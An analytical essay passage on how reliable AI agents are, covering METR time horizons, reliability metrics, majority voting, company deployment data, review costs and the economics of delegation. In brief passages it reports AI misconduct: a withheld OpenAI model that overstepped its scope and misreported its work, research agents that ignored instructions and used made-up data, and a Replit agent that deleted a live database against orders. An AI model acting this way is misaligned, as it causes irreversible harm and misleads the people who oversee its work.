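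The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon one sixty-ninth. Each further nine, as in 99.9%, divides the horizon by another ten. Using METR's 2025 estimate that horizons doubled every seven months, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If horizons double every four months, as some later estimates suggest, the delay is about two years.

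Ord thought a constant failure rate would suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant rate would predict. In METR's data, they completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the figure for six-hour tasks.) People may be better at fixing their mistakes, but Ord points out that mixing strong and weak performers would produce the same pattern.

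METR's later results fit the model much less well:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

The first three rows use METR's older set of tasks. The last row uses the larger set from 2026, and METR has since revised its 14.5 hours to about 12. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, the 50% horizon more than doubled, but the 80% horizon grew by only two minutes. *tdko's shortform*, a forum post about GPT-5's result, noted that one curve from the *AI 2027* forecasters put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025.

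Over a longer period, the 80% horizon on the newer tasks rose roughly a hundredfold, from 37 seconds for GPT-4 to about an hour for Opus 4.6 three years later. Models have therefore become much more dependable at tasks of a fixed length, though the 50% horizon grew faster, about two hundredfold. It's less clear that the gap between the two horizons will keep widening, since METR's original paper found almost identical doubling times, 204 days at 80% and 207 at 50%.

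### Why the simple model misses

Chance may explain part of the miss. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. But in Ord's model, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes implies a 50% horizon of 1 hour 24 minutes, below the bottom of that range. For chance to explain all of the miss, the 50% estimate would have to be too high and the 80% estimate, which is also uncertain, too low.

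METR also calculates both horizons from a single fitted curve. If a model fails a few tasks that take people seconds, the curve flattens and the 80% horizon shrinks, even if the model does no worse on half-hour tasks. A commenter in the forum discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* suspected that this had happened to Opus 4.5. The commenter also pointed out that the model had completed about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to 16. The time a task takes a person is evidently only a rough guide to how hard it is for the model.

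Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after another researcher fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$P = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The value for models hadn't changed much as they improved.

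The shape makes little difference near the 50% horizon and a huge difference far from it. For an agent, or a person, with a 50% horizon of five hours, the formula gives:

| Value of k | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | 10% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 4 minutes | 97 minutes | 17 hours |
| 0.6 (typical model) | 16 seconds | 45 minutes | 37 hours |
| 0.37 (people) | 0.2 seconds | 14 minutes | 128 hours |

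The estimate that people can work dependably for only a fifth of a second isn't credible, because it comes from extending a curve far beyond the tasks used to fit it. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull does, and Ord notes that it gives 99% horizons 20 times as long. He concludes that the horizons that matter for much useful work are "deeply uncertain". METR said in its original paper that it couldn't measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

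### Whether agents get safer as they go

A falling curve of this kind doesn't necessarily mean that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within every task, but its half-life is ten hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the rest. Overall, it would complete 59% of one-hour tasks, 47% of two-hour tasks and 38% of four-hour tasks. If the same constant failure rate applied to all tasks, an agent that completed 59% of one-hour tasks would complete only 12% of four-hour tasks. The mixed average falls more slowly because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from tasks with the ten-hour half-life.

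Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves can't separate these explanations, however much data METR collects, but that repeated attempts at the same task can help. If the failure rate is constant, an agent should succeed at both of two attempts at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds at a single two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. If the early minutes are the riskiest, it should succeed at both one-hour attempts less often, because it has to get through those minutes twice.

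Zhao found no model for which METR's data clearly showed a falling rate. For the five leading models in METR's first release, both attempts succeeded more often than even a constant rate would predict. This could mean that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, or only that human working time measures difficulty loosely, so tasks of the same length range from trivial to impossible for a model. On METR's newer set of tasks, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times.

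The repeated attempts are also direct evidence about reliability. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of METR's sets of attempts were unanimous, either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Another reanalysis Zhao cites found that the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. A constant failure rate would make it four times shorter. Success on METR's tasks therefore depends more on which task an agent gets than on luck, and a few attempts at a task help predict the next one. Some of this agreement may be an artefact, though, since attempts launched together can fail together when the test software has a fault.

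### Fifteen models, five attempts each

Rabanser and colleagues measured this directly and reached a gloomier conclusion. The revised version of their study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code, and people typically get over 90% right. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds, and a program compares the final state of the airline's database with the correct one. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

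Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so that most remaining variation came from sources such as server load. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions in five ways, with typos and abbreviations but the same meaning. In further runs, they made some tool calls fail or changed data formats, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

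For consistency of outcome, the formula for each task is

$$C = (2p - 1)^2$$

where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. At 80% success the score is 0.36, and at 50% it is 0. The average over all tasks is the agent's outcome consistency. Rabanser and colleagues combine it with two other kinds of consistency: whether the agent takes similar actions each time, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money.

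Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, so an agent that falls from 80% to 72% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.9. Predictability covers calibration, which is how closely an agent's confidence matches its accuracy, and discrimination, which is whether it gives higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Safety combines how often an agent breaks rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, with how much harm could result. The overall reliability score is a simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is reported separately because high scores on the other measures could hide rare but severe failures.

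Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Models became noticeably better at estimating how often they would be right (calibration). Safety also improved noticeably. Recent models broke far fewer rules, and most of the remaining violations were minor. The most common were wrong charges and refunds. Consistency improved little, and so did models' ability to tell which of their answers were wrong (discrimination). On GAIA, discrimination worsened in some of the newest models.

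*New Paper*, the researchers' summary of the study's first version, put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. The researchers have since corrected a mistake in the calculation, so the range is approximate. An agent would score 30% if it succeeded on 77% of its attempts at every task, and 75% if it succeeded on 93%. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their advantage in reliability was smaller than their advantage in accuracy.

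Most agents coped well with broken tools but were much more sensitive to rephrased instructions, especially on GAIA. But the broken-tool test was fairly easy. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of calls, but according to their published pseudocode, the test software retried each faulty call up to three times, with a rising chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls would have left the agent with a failure to handle.

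### How much the flat scores prove

The study is narrow in ways that its authors acknowledge. It used two benchmarks, tested each agent with only one scaffold per benchmark, and relied on a language model to judge safety. Other measures or weightings would also be reasonable. For brainstorming, an agent that gives the same answer every time would be worse. Each agent also made only five attempts per task, which can inflate its score for outcome consistency. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.20 because five attempts can't split evenly and sometimes all go the same way by luck.

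A more serious problem with the consistency formula is that it can lower a model's score for sometimes solving tasks that an older model always failed. Suppose an old model always solves four tasks out of ten and never solves the other six, while a new model always solves eight, including the original four, and solves the last two half the time. The old model scores 1 for consistency and the new one 0.8, but the new model is no less dependable, since it does everything the old one did just as reliably. Consistency scores can therefore stay flat while the number of tasks people can rely on a model to do rises substantially. The share of tasks solved five times out of five would show that rise better.

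Rabanser and colleagues also address a related objection, that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model that gets everything right must be consistent, and can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence. But they consider this irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep making the tests harder. Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can still differ in reliability, as the steady and erratic agents did.

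The reply is right about work at the limit of what models can do. It is weaker for a fixed job, such as extracting dates from invoices, where accuracy can get close to 100% and make the results consistent too. METR's 80% horizons suggest that this has happened for many jobs. But people tend to give better models harder work, so users of each new model may see about as many failures as before.

### How reliable is reliable enough

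The aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours can make every model look hopeless, but people don't meet it either. Human reliability analysis, a branch of engineering that grew up largely around nuclear power, estimates how often people make mistakes in different kinds of work. HEART, a widely used method from the 1980s, starts from standard rates and raises them for problems such as time pressure or inexperience:

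| Kind of work | Standard error rate |
|---|---|
| Complex task needing a high level of understanding and skill | 16%, about 1 in 6 |
| Routine, well-practised task done quickly | 2%, or 1 in 50 |
| Completely familiar task in good conditions | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 |

These rates are rough because they combine measurements with expert judgement. Checkers also miss errors. Swain and Guttmann's standard 1983 handbook for nuclear plants assumes that someone checking another person's routine work against written instructions will miss about one error in ten.

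The aviation target applies to aircraft systems, not pilots. Manufacturers meet it mainly with backup systems, so an aircraft is lost only if several unlikely failures coincide. An individual model should be compared with an individual person, and a model inside a system of checks with a person inside a similar system. A model that gets 2% of routine requests wrong is about as good as a busy clerk when each is considered alone. It may be worse when the surrounding checks are included, if the clerk's checks aren't there for the model or don't catch the kind of mistakes it makes.

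The acceptable error rate also depends on what a mistake costs. If a person can check an answer for $5 and would catch any mistake, checking is worth the money only when the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost is more than $5. For a wrong refund that costs $20 to fix, a company could let a model work alone with an error rate of up to 25%. For a mistake that costs $50,000, the limit is 1 in 10,000. A model with a 1% error rate would be well within the first limit but at 100 times the second. An irreversible mistake, such as deleting an archive that has no backup, should be treated like the $50,000 mistake even if it happens in one line of a routine job.

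Very low error rates are also hard to establish. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent attempts, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Five flawless attempts at each of 26 tasks would rule out rates above about 2%, assuming that repeated attempts at the same task are independent. To establish a rate below 1 in 10,000, an agent would need about 30,000 attempts without a mistake, on tasks that represent its real work. To establish a rate below one failure per billion hours, it would need about three billion hours without a failure. Aircraft engineers can't test for that either, so they calculate the rate from the failure rates of components and how the components back each other up, which works only if they know which failures are independent.

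### Voting, checking and trying again

Engineers have long built dependable systems from unreliable parts, and developers can do the same with models. The simplest method is a majority vote. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time (all three are right 72.9% of the time, and exactly two are right 24.3%). With five such judges, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 90% of the time, no matter how many judges there are.

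Models from different companies share many of their mistakes, so real votes fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 5% of questions fool all the judges, and that the judges make independent mistakes on the rest, so that each is still right 90% of the time overall. A majority vote of three judges is then right 94% of the time, and adding more judges can never raise that above 95%.

Another method is to check each answer and try again if it fails. With a perfect check, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would need at most three attempts on 99.9% of tasks. If the check accepts every right answer but also a fifth of the wrong ones, about 2% of accepted answers will be wrong, even with unlimited attempts. Past a certain point, improving the check raises reliability more than improving the agent or allowing more attempts. Retrying also works only if a failed attempt does no damage. An agent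 can safely rewrite a bad paragraph, but trying a payment again doesn't recover money already sent to the wrong supplier.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at the technology company Cognizant used voting to complete a task of over a million steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models had usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, and almost never with many more.

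The MAKER system gives each move to a separate model call. Models become less reliable as their input grows, so each call receives only the information it needs for that step, and returns one move and the resulting position. The system discards answers in the wrong format, since these are more likely to contain a wrong move, and repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

If the right move has probability p on each call and there is only one competing wrong move, the right one wins with probability

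$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

For a model that gets 99% of moves right, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring the winning move to lead by one more vote makes a wrong move about a hundred times rarer but adds only about one call per step. This is why Meyerson and colleagues could finish the puzzle without a mistake using fairly small, non-reasoning models. The method would not have worked without dividing the puzzle into steps, because voting between complete solutions can't help if every million-move solution contains a mistake.

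Like any majority vote, this works only if the right move is more likely than any wrong one at every step. The success is therefore evidence that the right move was the model's most likely choice in all of the million positions it met. That is impressive, but it also reflects how well the puzzle suited the method. Every move follows the same simple rule, the researchers had divided the task into steps in advance, and the program could count votes because two calls that agreed gave exactly the same answer.

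Meyerson and colleagues anticipate the objection that a short conventional program could solve the puzzle. They reply that they wanted to find out whether a system built on language models could carry out a very long task, and the experiment answers that question. They leave open how a system could divide a task into good steps by itself. Someone who asks an agent to find out why sales fell in March can't list the steps beforehand, because each depends on the result of the previous one. Two good analysts might also choose different next steps, which a vote would count as disagreement. The researchers suggest that a model could judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing, but the vote would then be only as reliable as the model's judgments.

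Later theoretical work treats MAKER as one case of a more general design. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) models agents that each solve part of a problem and check one another's work, and finds conditions under which the remaining errors fall almost to zero. The model assumes that an agent either establishes a claim soundly or leaves it open, so it doesn't cover agents that debate in ordinary language, whose arguments can be persuasive but wrong. Further discussion among such agents could spread a mistake instead of removing it.

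## Deployed systems: how much people can hand over

OpenAI's researchers give agents whatever work they need done, without first dividing it into identical steps, and the company has tried to measure how often the agents succeed. Its first figures, published in September 2026, cover January to July. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once.

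According to OpenAI's November update, the share of tasks that agents finished on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

The success rate varies widely with the kind of work. Agents did well at monitoring training runs and, according to iXBT, answered technical questions successfully 72% of the time. They succeeded only 35% of the time at launching training runs and 29% at building environments for training and testing models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives rates for broader groups of tasks between August and October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. It also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

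OpenAI also announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with failing on most four-hour tasks, because a system that can complete some longer tasks may still have a low success rate.

The researchers value the agents highly. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In October the median researcher's agent use would have cost an outside customer $2,400 a day. An agent that fails half the time can be worth that much if its failures are easy to spot and discard.

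### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

Google published a similar chart of its own staff's tasks, for a single period, when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presents the model as built for real-world coding and office work. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses both companies' data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what people can hand over to agents. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for impossible requests and faulty tools.

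He compares these figures with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models that METR has tested, an increase of about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Extending that relationship to the newest models gives horizons of roughly six hours, which is 41 times Google's figure, and roughly nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's.

METR's formula allows a rough check on the OpenAI figure. Suppose that tasks of two to four hours typically take 2.8 hours and tasks of four to eight hours 5.7 (the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale). The curve through the two success rates then gives these horizons:

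| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since this calculation includes none of his adjustments and extends a curve drawn through two points to tasks far shorter than those at either point. Over time, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark pace, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. METR's estimates for Claude models followed the same pattern between 2025 and 2026. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

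One reason the gap could look bigger than it is is that people at work often ask for things that are vague or can't be done, and a human colleague would fail at some of those too. If a tenth of the requests at OpenAI were impossible for anyone, the October estimate in the table would rise from 16 minutes to 26, and if a fifth were, it would rise to 44. Nobody outside the company knows the true share, and a high success rate is especially sensitive to it. Naam says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions, and even 44 minutes is far less than nine hours.

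The benchmark and the company data also measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and someone who works on the same system every day may finish it up to ten times as fast. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take one of METR's testers more than two and a half hours. Correcting for the full factor of ten would cut Naam's gaps to about threefold and fourfold, or roughly two doublings. A rule of thumb could easily be off by that much when extended to untested models. But ten is the top of the range, and the correction should be smaller if OpenAI's classifier estimated how long the work would take an ordinary engineer.

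The kind of work people delegate changes as well. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If people also gave agents messier jobs of the same length, success rates would understate how much the agents had improved. OpenAI warns of the opposite effect, since its researchers may have learned which jobs agents do well and handed over more of those, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the models. We can't tell from the data which effect was larger.

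Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, defends the benchmark trend with a finding from METR's original study. METR rated its tasks for messiness and found that models did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar rate. On that evidence, models' performance on real work should trail their benchmark results by a roughly constant lag. But none of METR's tasks was as messy as original research, and the flat 80% estimate suggests that the lag is growing where people need dependable results.

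Naam's factor of 33 probably overstates how misleading the benchmarks are. Still, someone who wants to leave a task unattended and come back to find it done should plan around tasks of minutes, or perhaps an hour, rather than a working day. Naam concedes in an earlier essay that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

### Paid and professional work

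OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work, with tasks from 44 occupations including nursing, law and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own jobs, and a typical task took them about seven hours. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At the launch in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI has since moved to a second version of the test. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports a further gain of 6.2% on that version for GPT-6.2 Astra, with 22% fewer output tokens.

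Models have done well by the standard of a typical professional on tasks with clear instructions and all the files attached. But a grader may prefer a better-written report that contains a wrong figure, so a win doesn't mean a client could use the work without reading it first. Graders also judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic, meaning the advice could have done serious harm.

Results on the Remote Labor Index look very different. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as architectural drawings, animated videos and games. The median project took 11.5 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as readily as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. Agents were still failing at more than 95% in the spring of 2026, before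 the release of GPT-6 Astra and the other models that now lead most tests.

The two tests give such different results because GDPval measures which of two pieces of work, often documents or spreadsheets, is better, while the Remote Labor Index measures whether an entire project is good enough to pay for. Many projects failed there because pieces were missing or files wouldn't open. An architect who orders plans and a 3D model but receives only the plans, however good, still has to find someone to make the model.

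Agents can also fail at long work while they still have plenty of time and money. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that spent six days on research and wrote papers that human researchers rejected. The agents proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, then dropped them after testing them on poor or made-up data. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half their budget unspent. Automated reviews pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They also ignored explicit instructions about the length of the paper and how much time to spend exploring. A supervisor who was there on the second day could have corrected most of this.

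### When review becomes the constraint

GDPval includes a calculation of how much time an expert would save by trying a model first. Doing the tasks took 404 minutes on average and reviewing a finished piece of work took 109. If w is the chance that the model's work is good enough, the expected time is

$$T = 109 + (1 - w) \times 404$$

plus a few minutes for the model itself. GPT-5 matched or beat the experts about 39% of the time, which gives an expected time of 356 minutes and makes the expert only 1.13 times as fast. At GPT-5.4's 83%, the same formula gives 178 minutes, or 2.3 times as fast. A model that never failed would still make her only 3.7 times as fast if she had to review everything. To go beyond that, she would have to check faster or check less.

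Software developers may already be running into this limit. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but developers released only 30% more software, and downloads didn't rise correspondingly. If writing code were 36% of the work behind a release, and review, testing and deciding what to build were the other 64%, making only the coding 2.8 times as fast would raise output by about 30%. This split is only an illustration, because some of the extra activity may have been small changes or abandoned experiments, and the downloads suggest that people had little use for some of the software developers released.

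Review can also fall behind without anyone noticing at first. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that hadn't. The adopters added far more code at first, but the increase faded after about two months. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 40%, and both stayed high. The researchers found that the extra complexity later helped slow the projects down. The tools were from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may write tidier code, but a project that merges code faster than people can understand it will still have problems eventually.

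By October, each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per calendar day, more than anyone can read closely. Researchers there complained of "AI slop", low-quality output that needs close review before anyone builds on it. OpenAI charges far less for GPT-6.2 Sol than for Astra, but using a cheaper model doesn't help much with review, because an hour of a reviewer's time costs the same whichever model wrote the code.

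### One delegation decision

Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes, and checking a model's attempt at it takes her 15. If 20% of the attempts are unusable, redoing them adds an average of 12 minutes per job (20% of 60). Delegating therefore takes an average of 27 minutes of her time, less than half of what she would spend doing the job herself.

Now suppose that some mistakes get through, and that each takes 3,000 minutes, about six working days, to fix. If 2% of delegated jobs go out with such a mistake, that adds an average of 60 minutes per job. The person makes this kind of mistake in 1% of the jobs she does herself, which adds an average of 30 minutes. Delegating a job then takes 87 minutes on average, and doing it herself takes 90.

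In general, with checking time c, a share f of results that fail the check, working time H, loss L from an undetected mistake, and undetected error rates e_m for delegated jobs and e_p for the person's own, delegating is worthwhile if

$$c + fH + e_m L < H + e_p L$$

A three-minute advantage is easy to lose:

| Change to the example | Delegating | Doing it herself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 minutes | 90 minutes |
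| Checking takes 20 minutes instead of 15 | 92 | 90 |
| 2.5% of delegated jobs go out wrong instead of 2% | 102 | 90 |
| She makes a mistake in 0.8% of her own jobs instead of 1% | 87 | 84 |
| A mistake costs 300 minutes instead of 3,000 | 33 | 63 |
| A mistake costs 30,000 minutes | 627 | 360 |

The example also assumes that the 2% covers every mistake in delegated jobs, including any she makes while redoing the failed ones. If the 2% excluded her own mistakes, her usual 1% error rate on that fifth of the jobs would add another six minutes, and she should do the work herself.

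Rushing the check makes things worse in this case. If she skims each result in five minutes and misses mistakes in an extra 1% of jobs, 3% of jobs go out wrong and she redoes 19%. She saves nearly 11 minutes of work per job but adds 30 minutes of expected losses, which brings the total to 106 minutes. When a mistake loses only 300 minutes, skimming cuts the total from 33 minutes to about 25. The right amount of checking therefore depends on the job, even if the same model does both jobs.

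Few people know these numbers for their own work. Checking time is easy to measure, but uncaught mistakes go uncounted, and they largely determine the result when mistakes are serious. People misjudge even the time they spend. In 2025, METR's Becker and colleagues randomly decided whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 real tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they thought it had made them 20% faster. They might well be faster with current models, but they wouldn't necessarily estimate the difference any better.

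### What people demand of machines

The calculation treats a machine's mistake and a person's mistake as equally bad, but many people don't. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do as students. People who had seen a statistical model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to bet on it than those who hadn't, even though it was more accurate than the human forecasters. In a later experiment, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

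Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that ordinary people followed numerical advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. People seem to lose some of this initial trust when they see a machine fail. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found that people generalise more readily from one government algorithm's mistake to other algorithms than from one official's mistake to other officials. This can be sensible, because copies of a model share its faults, and models from different companies have many faults in common.

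The clearest numbers come from research on self-driving cars. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed people in China about the risks they would accept and concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers before people would tolerate them. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) traced part of this demand to drivers' belief that they are safer than average. Someone who thinks she has half the usual risk of a crash won't want a car that is only as safe as the average driver.

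Demanding a high level of safety can also do harm. Kalra and Groves (2017), at RAND, estimated that allowing self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than people would save many more lives over the following decades than waiting until they are nearly perfect. At least one company seems to have met the stricter standard. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them at Waymo, reported about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over 56.7 million miles, which makes the cars six or seven times as safe by that measure. Waymo's cars don't run on language models alone, and the company chose where they drove, so the result is better evidence about what people will accept than about chatbots.

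If customers made the same demand of the model in the delegation example, no more than 0.25% of delegated jobs could go out wrong, compared with 1% of the jobs the person does herself. A model with a rate of 1% would fail that standard, even though delegating to it would take 57 minutes per job instead of 90. The stricter demand may be partly justified, because a person can apologise, explain her mistake and lose her licence, and the victims know whom to sue.

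People who already use language models also worry about reliability. Huang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used Claude to interview over 80,000 Claude users about their hopes and fears for AI. Unreliability was the most cited concern, raised by about 27%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22%. These users chose to take part, so they don't represent the public. But they have experience relying on a model, and people who had given up on one because it kept making mistakes presumably didn't take part.

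### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI held back

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it wasn't dependable enough. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users.

Both faults matter more as people delegate more. If a model only answers questions, the worst it can do outside its instructions is write something the user didn't want. An agent with access to a company's systems can change a setting nobody asked it to touch. If it then describes its work inaccurately, the person checking will look in the wrong place. In the delegation example, the first fault increases the harm a mistake does and the second increases the share of mistakes that go undetected, and a higher benchmark score doesn't compensate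 for either.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after it announced that it was holding back 6.1, and says that the new model's documents and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely. By then it had resumed training its most capable models, with their internet access cut off. OpenAI based both decisions on its own tests, and because it competes with Anthropic, it has reasons to want a quick fix to be good enough. The release also implies only that OpenAI found 6.2 acceptable for general use, so the seven weeks don't show how long it would take to reach a much stricter standard.

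### Work that can absorb mistakes

Some teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where colleagues could bring experiments that wouldn't run. Researchers started asking agents instead, so attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped its office hours. Researchers can tolerate an adviser that is right 72% of the time, which would be alarming in a hospital, because a wrong suggestion wastes a few minutes and they usually notice the error when the experiment still doesn't run.

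Other uses work the same way. A novelist who asks for 20 titles needs one good one, and a chemist can use a model's ideas for new compounds if the laboratory will test them anyway. Only the model's best attempt matters for this kind of work, so a more capable model is an improvement even if it is erratic.

In a payroll run, by contrast, every payment needs to be right. Getting the others right doesn't make up for a wrong one, and an employee may not notice for months that her pension contribution is missing. Drug doses, court filings and changes to a live database are similar. In these cases an organisation can hand over little more than it can check, unless it has evidence from its own work that the model's error rate is very low.

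How much people can hand over to an agent depends partly on how they set up the job. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database despite an instruction to change nothing. The customer recovered the data because an earlier copy still existed. If a company lets an agent work on a copy, or prepare payments for a person to approve, a mistake that would have taken weeks to fix might take minutes. That can make delegation worthwhile even if the model doesn't improve, although someone still has to check the payments.
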